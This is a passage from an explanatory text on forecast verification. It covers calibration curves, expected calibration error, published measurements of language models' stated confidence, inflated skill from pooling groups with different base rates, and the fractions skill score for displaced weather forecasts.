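In the rain example, both groups are off by 0.1, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. The base rate is 0.4, and the two observed frequencies, 0.7 and 0.1, each differ from it by 0.3, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16.

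A forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.24, so the skill against the base rate is 1 − 0.16/0.24, or one third. In general, skill equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. A group therefore adds to skill only if its observed frequency is closer to the stated probability than to the base rate. JWGFVR marks the boundary with a "no skill" line halfway between the diagonal and a horizontal line at the base rate.

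The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when all the forecasts in a bin have the same probability. If a bin mixes forecasts of 71% and 79%, the sum differs from the score, though usually only slightly.

### Perfect calibration without skill

Suppose the forecaster had stated 40% on all 100 days. All the forecasts would then fall into one group, with a stated probability of 40% and an observed frequency of 40%. The group's point would lie exactly on the diagonal, so reliability would be 0, the best possible score. Resolution would also be 0, the Brier score would be 0.24 and the skill would be 0. The biased forecaster who said 80% and 20% was less well calibrated but much more useful.

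*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can get perfect calibration by issuing climatology every time. Similarly, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that on question-answering benchmarks, a model that always states its overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero, even though it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

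A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still score much worse than one who can tell likely cases from unlikely ones. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the example of a population in which the event has a 90% chance for half the cases and a 10% chance for the other half. Someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Someone who can tell the two halves apart, and says 90% or 10% accordingly, has an expected score of 0.09.

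Among calibrated forecasters, sharper ones are better, because when every stated probability equals the observed frequency, resolution equals the variance of the forecasts. A claim of good calibration should therefore be reported with a measure of resolution, such as skill or AUC.

### Expected calibration error and its weaknesses

AI researchers usually summarize the curve by its expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group:

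ECE = (1/*N*) Σ *n* |*f* − *o*|

Here *f* is the average stated probability in each bin. The rain forecaster has an ECE of 0.10. An ECE does not show the direction of the errors, and it depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. If a system makes equal numbers of 90% forecasts that come true 70% of the time and 10% forecasts that come true 30% of the time, putting each group in its own bin gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20. With a single bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 50%, so the ECE is 0.

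Narrow bins add noise to the expected calibration error (ECE) because each bin contains few forecasts and ECE averages absolute differences, which never cancel. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 200 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.07. Dividing the same 200 forecasts into 20 bins raises it to about 0.10, while 2,000 forecasts in ten bins reduce it to about 0.02.

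Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated image classifier that was perfectly calibrated by construction. They drew a million samples of 200 forecasts each and used 15 bins of equal width, the most common choice at the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) was systematically large, even though the true error was zero. This bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least reliable for the best-calibrated systems.

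The choice of bins can reverse a conclusion. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared image classifiers after a standard recalibration and found a nearly linear relation between expected calibration error (ECE) and classification error. The number of bins determined whether more accurate models had lower or higher ECE.

The choice of binning rule does not always affect how models rank. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) for a model called Laya of 0.133 with 5 bins, 0.143 with 10 and 0.156 with 20. Two recalibrated versions kept the same order under every rule tested. An evaluator can compare results under several rules in minutes.

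Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of forecasts, and estimators that correct for the noise. They also propose using as many bins as possible, provided the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. They compared their own measure with the usual ECE by using each to choose the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. The usual ECE led to the right choice for three classifiers, and their measure for seven.

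### Uncertainty bands and isotonic regression

The calibration curve is also sensitive to the number of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins. The three diagrams looked very different, and the ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike near 25% that was an artifact of a nearly empty bin.

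Isotonic regression replaces fixed bins with the best-fitting curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The algorithm sorts the forecasts by stated probability and starts with each in its own group. Wherever the observed frequency drops from one group to the next, it merges the two, and it repeats this until no drops remain. If forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% have the outcomes no, yes, no, yes and yes, it merges the second and third into a group with a frequency of 50%. The values on the curve are then 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%.

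With this method, the data determine the number and width of the bins. For the leading European ensemble's forecasts at Niamey, the algorithm put all forecasts between 17% and 38% into one group, and it rained 12.5% of the time in that group. Another group covered forecasts from 40% to 81%, with rain 48.1% of the time. The evaluator chooses no settings, so two people with the same data will draw the same curve. The method assumes that the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises, and it will still fit some noise in a small sample.

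Evaluators can use a consistency band to judge the noise in a calibration curve. They assume that the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, then repeatedly draw random outcomes from the stated probabilities and redraw the curve. At each probability, a 90% band contains the middle 90% of these simulated curves. If the real curve stays inside the band, chance could explain its distance from the diagonal.

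In the rain example, if the 80% forecasts were perfectly calibrated, 35 or fewer rainy days out of 50 would still occur about 6% of the time. For the 20% forecasts, 5 or fewer out of 50 would occur about 5% of the time. Neither point alone is strong evidence of miscalibration, but together they are stronger, because a calibrated forecaster would see 40 or fewer rainy days in total only about 1% of the time. These calculations treat the days as independent. Rainy days often come in runs, so the real evidence would be weaker.

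### Measurements of language models' stated confidence

Four tests published in 2026 compare models' stated confidence with their results.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, word-for-word recall of well-known texts, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Fifteen models answered each question three times, with a probability from 0 to 100.

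In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models 3,136 questions from three public benchmarks and had them state their confidence on the same scale.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study that gave 11 models six sets of questions. Each question in one set, LifeEval, gives a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables supply the true probability.

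In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model stated a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model resolved nine of these, and the Lean proof assistant checked the proofs.

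| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 private multiple-choice | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| 200 private multiple-choice | Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| 200 private multiple-choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| 200 private multiple-choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 |
| 3,136 from public benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.08 |
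| 3,136 from public benchmarks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.15 |
| 692 on age at death | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.3% | 0.037 |
| 731 on age at death | Claude Haiku 3 | 52.7% | 0.270 |
| 87 open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 10.3% | 0.513 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differ by 1.5 percentage points in accuracy, but Opus 4.5 has twice the calibration error. Some of each error is noise because the test had only 200 questions, and repeating the same questions three times doesn't remove it. The difference in calibration error between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3 is much larger and was measured on more questions. These two models are almost equally accurate, but Sonnet's average confidence was 52.7%, close to its accuracy, while Haiku's was 79.7%.

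The age-at-death figures exclude answers in which a model seemed to have memorized the life tables. This exclusion affects comparisons with some other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest calibration error on the full set (0.025) but showed strong signs of memorized values in 71% of its answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score on the private questions, at 0.103. Murphy's split shows that Gemini got more answers right, while Opus's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. If each model had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, Opus would have scored 0.182 and Gemini 0.143. Relative to those baselines, Opus has a skill of 0.44 and Gemini 0.28.

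The choice of reference also affects the finding by ffrench-Constant and colleagues that five of the 15 models did worse than chance. Their baseline is a guesser who picks one of four options at random, states 25% confidence and expects a Brier score of 0.1875. That score is low partly because the guesser is predictably wrong most of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse, at 0.191, but was right 67.3% of the time. Always stating 67.3% confidence would have scored 0.220, so Opus 4.1's stated confidence did carry information.

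The conjecture study has the worst calibration and also the smallest sample. Here is its curve as a table:

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Every point is far below the diagonal. The five bands give a reliability of 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093, for a Brier score of 0.350 (the exact figure is 0.351). Stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A calibrated model asked only for problems above 50% would have resolved more than half of those it listed, so that restriction doesn't excuse the result.

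However, the order of the probabilities was informative, with an AUC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems it gave a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the probabilities to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate the chance of success. The evidence for the ranking is also thin, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

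### Whether newer models are better calibrated

Newer models are often better calibrated than their predecessors on the same questions, with clear exceptions. On the private questions, ECE fell from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Among Anthropic's Opus models, ECE rose from 0.124 for version 4.1 to 0.141 for 4.5, then fell to 0.069 for 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, was the worst calibrated.

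Michael and colleagues found a sharper reversal when they showed models a mix of true and invented answers, presented as the models' own, and asked how likely each was to be right. About 52% of the answers were right. Claude Sonnet 3.7's average estimate was 60%, and that of its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, was 96%.

Improvement on a fixed test can also be misleading. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 very hard expert questions. Scale Labs publishes each model's accuracy on it and a calibration error, which squares the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy before averaging them. The reference article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the figures for May 2026. Amazon's Nova Pro had an accuracy of 4.4% and a calibration error of 80 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46.4% and 51 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro had 44.3% and 38 points.

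Much of the improvement in those figures could come from higher accuracy alone rather than better self-knowledge. A model that always stated 90% confidence would have a calibration error of 86 points at Nova Pro's accuracy and 44 at Gemini's. The difference in calibration error between Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro is more informative because their accuracy is similar.

Much of the variation between tests comes from the "hard-easy effect", in which confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Psychologists have long known about this effect in people. Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across their question sets, but the gap depended on difficulty. When a guess at a person's age at death had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When the guess had to be within 20 years,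 the models were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. Almost any model will therefore look overconfident on a hard enough test.

### What recalibration can repair

A developer can correct a bad curve by recalibrating the forecasts, as weather services routinely do. If events given an 80% chance happen 70% of the time, the developer replaces every 80% with 70%.

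Relabeling the stated probabilities can improve the reliability term. In the rain example, changing 80% to 70% and 20% to 10% lowers that term from 0.01 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15, and raises skill from 0.33 to 0.375. Resolution stays at 0.09, so relabeling can't improve the scores further. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that no relabeling can recover information that the stated probabilities have already lost. If the relabeling keeps the forecasts in the same order, AUC also stays the same, apart from the treatment of ties.

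This limit is severe for language models because they tend to state the same few round numbers. Dai and Wang found that each model's three most common confidence values accounted for at least 78% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100% on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Recalibration can change the 100% to 79%, but it can't identify which of those answers are wrong.

The correction also has to be fitted on different data from the test data. On the data used to fit it, a flexible enough correction always produces a perfect curve, since it can relabel each forecast with its own outcome. In the conjecture study, replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency of its band would cut the Brier score from 0.351 to about 0.083, better than the 0.093 for always stating the 10.3% success rate. But if the nine successes had fallen among the 87 problems at random,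 the five bands would still have shown a resolution of about 0.004 on average. The observed resolution was 0.010, so a large part of the apparent skill could be noise.

Developers can set aside data for fitting the correction or use cross-fitting, which corrects each part of the data with a formula fitted to the other parts. With cross-fitting, Laya's ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.073 under temperature scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities with a single fitted number. The more flexible isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.108. Nkuiate and colleagues fitted corrections to UK temperature forecasts from October 2024 and tested them on the following three months.

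Even a correction fitted on separate data works only when new cases resemble the old ones. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average confidence of 92% on a set of science questions and was right 97% of the time. On the mixture of true and invented answers, its average confidence was 96%, but it was right only 52% of the time. A correction fitted to the science questions would raise its confidence slightly, making it even more overconfident on the mixture.

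## Simulated forecasts that score well without skill

A forecaster who knows only the base rates can be well calibrated but normally scores poorly on skill and AUC. But both scores can be high for such a forecaster if the evaluator pools groups of cases with different base rates. Hamill and Juras (2006) demonstrated this in *Measuring forecast skill* with simulated weather on two imaginary islands. They built the forecasts to have no skill, so any measured skill had to come from the scoring method.

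### Two islands with unpredictable weather

Two islands lie far apart on an ocean planet where forecasters can know nothing about the weather beyond each island's climate. Daily maximum temperatures on the warm island are normally distributed with a mean of +α and a standard deviation of 1. On the cold island, the mean is −α. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero.

For each day on each island, Hamill and Juras drew the observed temperature at random from that island's climate. They drew another 100 temperatures from the same climate as an ensemble, and one more as a single forecast. The forecast draws were independent of the observed temperature. They simulated 40,000 days for each value of α, pooled the days from both islands, and calculated three scores in the usual way: the Brier skill score, a skill score derived from AUC, and the equitable threat score (the modern name for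 Gilbert's chance-corrected threat score).

When the islands had the same climate, all three scores were zero. As the climates became more different, all three scores rose, although the forecasts on each island were still random draws.

For means of +1 and −1, the apparent skill is easy to calculate exactly if the forecaster states the true climatological probability instead of estimating it from 100 draws. Every day, the forecaster gives the chance of a temperature above zero as 84% on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and the expected Brier score on both is 0.133. When the islands are pooled, the event happens on half of all days, so the reference forecast is 50% and scores 0.25. The apparent skill is 1 − 0.133/0.25, or 47%.

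AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen event from the pool has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. In 70.8% of such pairs, the event comes from the warm island and the non-event from the cold one, so the event has the higher forecast. In 2.5%, the islands are reversed and the event has the lower forecast. In the remaining 26.7%, both come from the same island and have the same forecast. The AUC is therefore 0.708 + 0.267/2, or 0.84.

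The same calculation for other climates gives the table below. Its last column uses the single random forecasts.

| Mean temperatures | Chance of the event (warm, cold) | Pooled Brier skill | Pooled AUC | Pooled equitable threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 69%, 31% | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| +1 and −1 | 84%, 16% | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| +2 and −2 | 98%, 2% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

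When each island is scored separately, every row has a skill of 0, because the reference equals the forecast (84% on the warm island), and an AUC of 0.5, because all the forecasts on an island tie.

### Simpson's paradox

The pooled reference forecast is 50% for both islands. The forecaster beats it only by knowing that one island is warmer than the other, which is common knowledge on the islands. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a resolution of 0.117, but all of that resolution comes from the difference between the islands and none from distinguishing between days on the same island.

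Hamill and Juras identified the effect as Simpson's paradox in a conference abstract, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics* (2006). Simpson's paradox occurs when pooled data show a relation that is absent or reversed in each group. Here, forecasts and outcomes are unrelated on either island but strongly related when the islands are pooled. Hamill and Juras also cite the statistician William Cochran's 1954 rule that two-by-two tables should be combined only if the event can be assumed equally likely in all of them.

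Pooling also makes real skill harder to see. If a meteorologist reduces the Brier score on both islands by a tenth, from 0.133 to 0.120, true skill rises from 0 to 10%. Pooled skill rises from 47% to 52%, so the meteorologist looks only slightly better than a forecaster with no skill.

Pooling data can make a score too high or too low. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated a model applied to two sets of scans, varying the share of positive cases in one set and the size of a shift in the model's scores on that set. Depending on the combination, the pooled AUC was higher or lower than the AUC within each set. Hamill and Juras say that overestimates are more common in their experience with weather forecasts.

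### Separate references and averages of within-group skill

One way to correct this is to give each group its own reference. The evaluator scores climatology using each island's own event frequency, averages those scores over all cases, and uses the average in the skill formula. In the worked case, this lowers the reference score from 0.25 to 0.133, and the skill is zero.

However, this doesn't give each group equal influence. In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras take two places where the forecast chance of heavy rain is 5% and no heavy rain falls. Climatology is 5% at one place, so the skill there is 0. At the other, climatology is 25% and the skill is 0.96. The average of the two skills is 0.48, but adding up the scores before calculating skill gives 0.92, even though each place has its own reference. This happens because the place with the larger reference error dominates the sum.

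A second island experiment shows how large this effect can be. The event was a temperature above 2, and both islands had a mean of 0. Forecasts on one island were random, while those on the other correlated at 0.9 with the observations. When both islands had a standard deviation of 1, the equitable threat scores were about 0 and 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19. Hamill and Juras then raised the standard deviation on the predictable island to 3, which made the event much more common there. That island's score rose only to 0.53, but the pooled score rose to 0.50 because nearly all the hits now came from that island.

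They therefore suggest calculating skill within each group, then averaging the results weighted by the number of cases in each group. The same method works for AUC and the equitable threat score. However, a group with few cases can have an extreme score that distorts the average. Estimating each group's base rate from those few cases also makes the forecasts look worse than they are.

Another option is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the island's own median. This removes the problem but changes the question, and a farmer worried about frost still needs a forecast for zero degrees. Hamill and Juras advise evaluators to start, with any method, by scoring climatological forecasts and checking that they get zero.

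The islands example proves that pooled scores can indicate skill where none exists. It can't be used to estimate how much any published figure is inflated, because that depends on how much base rates vary among the cases. Measuring the inflation requires rescoring the real forecasts group by group. Hamill and Juras did this for forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States, in January and February from 1979 to 2003. Pooling the forecasts in one table gave an equitable threat score of 0.415. When they sorted places into six groups by how often such rain fell, the average score was about 0.28. The forecasts had real skill, but the usual pooled calculation made it look about 50% greater.

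### Age as the hidden island in disease prediction

In medicine, age often has the same effect as the island. Old people get more heart disease than young people, so a model can rank patients well by age alone. Christensen et al. (2021), in *Prediction of first cardiovascular disease event in 2.9 million individuals*, reported an AUC of 0.763 to 0.796 across Danish regions. A benchmark that used only age and sex scored only 0.012 to 0.015 lower. The model's additional data on education and medication added very little.

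An AI model with a similar AUC may have learned much more. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which adapts the design of the language model GPT-2 to medical histories. It uses a person's past diagnoses, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. The researchers trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, and tested it on another 100,639. Its average AUC for the next diagnosis was about 0.76.

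Shmatko and colleagues got that figure by calculating AUC separately for each sex and five-year age bracket, then averaging the results instead of pooling everyone, as Hamill and Juras recommend. A forecaster who knew only a person's sex and age bracket would score 0.5, so Delphi-2M's 0.76 reflects information beyond those two facts.

Some of that information enters the record shortly before the diagnosis. Shmatko and colleagues note that the next diagnosis often follows from an acute illness that has been developing for weeks or months. When the model could use only records from at least ten years before the diagnosis, its average AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70. In a stricter test, the model used records up to a cutoff date to predict diagnoses in a one-year window that began a year later. Its AUC was 0.69 in the UK data and 0.67 in Danish registries. The methods section describes age brackets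 for the 0.76 figure but not for these tests, so age differences may account for part of their results.

Shmatko and colleagues also compared Delphi-2M directly with predictions from age and sex, using the model to generate future medical histories for about 63,600 people from their records up to age 60. In the first year, 17% of the model's predicted diagnoses were correct, against 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone. After 20 years, the model's share was below 14%. Its skill score, the share of the possible improvement over age and sex that it achieved, was about 5% in the first year and at most about 2% after 20 years. Perfect prediction is impossible here, but the model's advantage over age and sex is clearly small at long range. For diabetes, the model also did worse than a single blood marker, HbA1c.

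Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Transformer*, trained a similar model on the records of 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, and reported an AUC for age and sex as well. The figures are medians across diseases, calculated within sex and five-year age groups:

| Time ahead | Model | Age and sex only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next diagnosis (median 42 days) | 0.871 | 0.657 | 0.214 |
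| 1 year | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.115 |
| 3 years | 0.706 | 0.650 | 0.056 |

In a further test on diagnoses made in 2024, the model predicted 80% of diseases better than age and sex did. It predicted death less well, with an AUC of 0.693 against 0.716 for age and sex.

The AUCs in the age-and-sex column are higher than expected, because a baseline that gives everyone in a group the same risk should score 0.5 within that group. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why. Age differences within the five-year groups could contribute, but if the risk of a disease doubled over five years, they would raise the AUC only to about 0.56. Until the rest of the gap is explained, 0.65 is a safer reference than 0.5 for this model. Delphi-2M's age brackets are equally wide, so its true reference may also be above 0.5.

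### Detecting the data set instead of the illness

Researchers often combine small data sets, and each data set can then act like one of the islands above. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, examined five collections of recordings from 590 speakers. The share of speakers with depression ranged from 11% in one collection to 52% in another. A forecaster who knew only each speaker's collection, and forecast that collection's base rate, would have an AUC of 0.697. The formula for this AUC uses only the number of cases and non-cases in each group, and it gives the same 0.84 as above for the two islands.

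Speech models could easily exploit this. Simple classifiers identified the collection from the audio with at least 97.5% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the recordings differ in language and task. Depression classifiers using six different representations of the speech had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.73 when training and test data came from all five collections. When Polak and colleagues tested the depression classifiers on a collection left out of training, the AUCs were 0.43 to 0.48, no better than chance.

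A new collection also brings a new microphone and perhaps a new language, so that drop could have other causes. Polak and colleagues therefore removed speakers until every collection had about 19% with depression. The AUC from knowing only the collection fell to 0.501. The gap between pooled and left-out results shrank from 0.206 to 0.023 for one representation and from 0.113 to −0.032 for another. Removing a similar number of speakers without changing the base rates barely changed the gap. The confidence intervals are wide, but the comparison is good evidence that differing base rates caused much of the gap.

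Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting 0.697 from a model's AUC to find its "real" skill. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives a formula for AUC as an average over pairs, some within a group and some across groups. The pooled AUC doesn't show whether a model uses the collection's identity fully, partly or not at all, so the within-group AUC has to be measured.

Matching is one way to do that. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) tested whether voice recordings reveal a chronic lung disease, and age alone had an AUC of 0.721. The study therefore paired patients with healthy people of similar age, and interpreted the results only if age alone then scored at chance. Hamill and Juras recommend the same check for climatology. Matching left about 24 pairs from 67 participants, too few for a precise answer.

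### When pooling is legitimate

Pooling groups is harmless when they all have the same base rate. It is also safe when ranking systems by average Brier score on identical cases, because that comparison doesn't use a reference forecast. Pooling causes problems when an evaluator calculates skill relative to a single base rate, or when systems forecast different cases, as on some forecasting leaderboards.

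Hamill's slides address the objection that a pooled score is correct because it measures skill against the climatology of the whole pool. They reply that evaluators can calculate skill this way but shouldn't, because readers will credit the forecaster with the part of the score that comes from differences in climate. That is right for islanders, who already know where they live. But a health service choosing whom to screen from a population of all ages needs to rank people across ages as well as within them. Pooled AUC measures that ranking, but because the service already has everyone's date of birth, the pooled AUC should be compared with the AUC of age alone, not with 0.5.

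## Scoring near misses in space and time

The scores described so far compare a forecast with what happened at the same place and time. A forecaster who puts a thunderstorm in the next county gets no more credit than one who puts it a thousand kilometers away. Forecasting no storm can even score better than forecasting the right storm slightly out of place.

### The double penalty

Suppose a map is a single row of cells, where 1 means a storm and 0 means none. A storm hits cell 5, but the forecaster expected it in cell 6:

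| Cell | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Displaced forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Empty forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The displaced forecast loses a point in cell 5 for missing the storm and another in cell 6 for a false alarm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The empty forecast has half the error, though most people would find the displaced forecast more useful.

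Blurred forecasts score even better. Suppose a forecaster knows that the storm will hit one of five cells but can't tell which. Forecasting the storm in one cell chosen at random has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and forecasting no storm has an error of 1. Forecasting a value of 0.2 in each cell has an error of 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8.

The blurred forecast deserves the best score when it is a map of probabilities, because it accurately represents the uncertainty. A blurred forecast of rain amounts can be misleading. If the storm will drop 50 mm on one of the five cells, squared error favors a forecast of 10 mm in all five, and someone watching for floods would see only moderate rain.

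Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show that training on squared error produces the same blurring. Take a quantity with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the forecasts have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the outcomes, the expected squared error is:

σ² + 1 − 2ρσ = (1 − σ)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

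The mean squared error of unbiased forecasts is lowest when σ = ρ, where σ is the forecasts' standard deviation divided by that of the real weather, and ρ is the correlation between the two. Unless the correlation is perfect, the forecasts that score best therefore vary less than the real weather. With a correlation of 0.5, forecasts that vary as much as the real weather (σ = 1) have an error of 1, in units of the weather's variance, which is no better than forecasting the average every day. Halving σ reduces the error to 0.75.

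Small weather features are harder to predict than large ones, so a model trained to minimize squared error loses mainly fine detail. Subich and colleagues tracked this during the training of a version of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km, the model first smoothed its forecasts, then restored the variation only about as fast as their correlation with the real weather improved.

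A model can reduce the second term of the formula, 2σ(1 − ρ), by making σ smaller. To prevent this, they replaced σ in that term with the larger of σ² and 1, so that shrinking the variation no longer helps, and applied the new formula separately at each spatial scale. Retraining GraphCast this way took about 26 days on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a similar model from scratch. The model's effective resolution, the smallest scale at which its forecasts vary realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

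AI weather models can produce realistic detail without losing much skill. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) trained versions of a European AI ensemble model with different scores. A version trained with the CRPS at each point and one trained with a score that evaluates each point together with its neighbors had broadly similar skill. In a second set of experiments, every training method that explicitly accounted for spatial scale made the maps more realistic.

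### The fractions skill score

Neighborhood verification deals with the double penalty by comparing forecast and outcome within a window instead of point by point. Its most widely used score is the fractions skill score (FSS), which Roberts and Lean introduced in 2008. An evaluator calculates it in four steps:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 10 mm of rain, and mark every cell above it with 1 and every other cell with 0, on both the forecast map and the observed map.
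2. Center a window on each cell and find the fraction of its cells marked 1. Call this fraction *f* on the forecast map and *x* on the observed map.
3. Add up the squared differences between *f* and *x* over all cells.
4. Divide by the sum of all the squared fractions, which is what step 3 would give if the two maps never overlapped, and subtract the result from 1.

As a formula:

FSS = 1 − Σ(*f* − *x*)² / (Σ*f*² + Σ*x*²)

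A perfect forecast scores 1, and one with no overlap scores 0. With a window of one cell, the displaced storm has a squared difference of 2 and a divisor of 2, so its FSS is 0.

With a three-cell window, the observed storm gives a fraction of 1/3 in cells 4, 5 and 6, and the forecast storm gives 1/3 in cells 5, 6 and 7. The fractions differ only in cells 4 and 7, so the squared differences sum to 2/9. The divisor is 6/9, so the FSS is 1 − 2/6, or 2/3. With a five-cell window, the nonzero fractions are 1/5 and the FSS is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

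A forecast that places a single storm *d* cells out of position scores 1 − *d*/*n* with a window of *n* cells, or 0 if the window is smaller than the displacement. An empty forecast scores 0 with every window, so it no longer beats the forecast with the displaced storm.

### The smallest useful window

Any forecast with the right number of storms will score well if the window is wide enough, so evaluators look for the smallest window at which the forecast is useful. They usually set the target FSS halfway between a perfect score of 1 and the expected single-cell score of a random forecast with the right number of storms. That expected score equals the base rate *b*, so the target is (1 + *b*)/2.

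Suppose a storm occupies one cell in a ring of 20 (a ring avoids complications at the edges). The base rate is then 0.05 and the target is 0.525. The table compares forecasts that misplace the storm by one cell and by four cells with a forecast that places it at random.

| Window (cells) | One cell off | Four cells off | Random position (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.15 |
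| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The first forecast reaches the target with a three-cell window and the second with a nine-cell window. For rare events, the smallest useful window is therefore about twice the displacement. With 3 km cells, the second forecast would be useful to someone who only needed to know which 27 km stretch the storm would hit.

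The last column shows that a random storm's score also rises with the window and, on average, passes the target at 11 cells. A forecast should therefore also beat a random forecast scored with the same window. The storm four cells off beats it at nine cells, but only by 0.56 to 0.45.

### Over-prediction and smoothing under the FSS

In *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, Antonio (2026) analyzed mathematically whether a forecaster can raise the FSS by making a forecast less realistic. The analysis changes one property of the forecast at a time and holds the others fixed, which is seldom possible with real forecasts.

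The FSS is often higher for forecasts that predict too large an area of rain. Suppose that, at some window size, the observed fractions have a standard deviation equal to their mean, and the forecast fractions have the same standard deviation but are uncorrelated with the observed ones. Antonio's formula then gives an FSS of 0.50 for a forecast with the right total area of rain and 0.58 for one with 73% too much. With a correlation of 0.5, the FSS is highest at 30% too much, but it rises only from 0.750 to 0.768.

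Evaluators can prevent this by using percentile thresholds. They mark the wettest 5% of cells on each map instead of the cells with more than 10 mm, so the marked area is the same on both maps. The score then doesn't measure whether the forecast amounts were too high, so evaluators have to report that separately.

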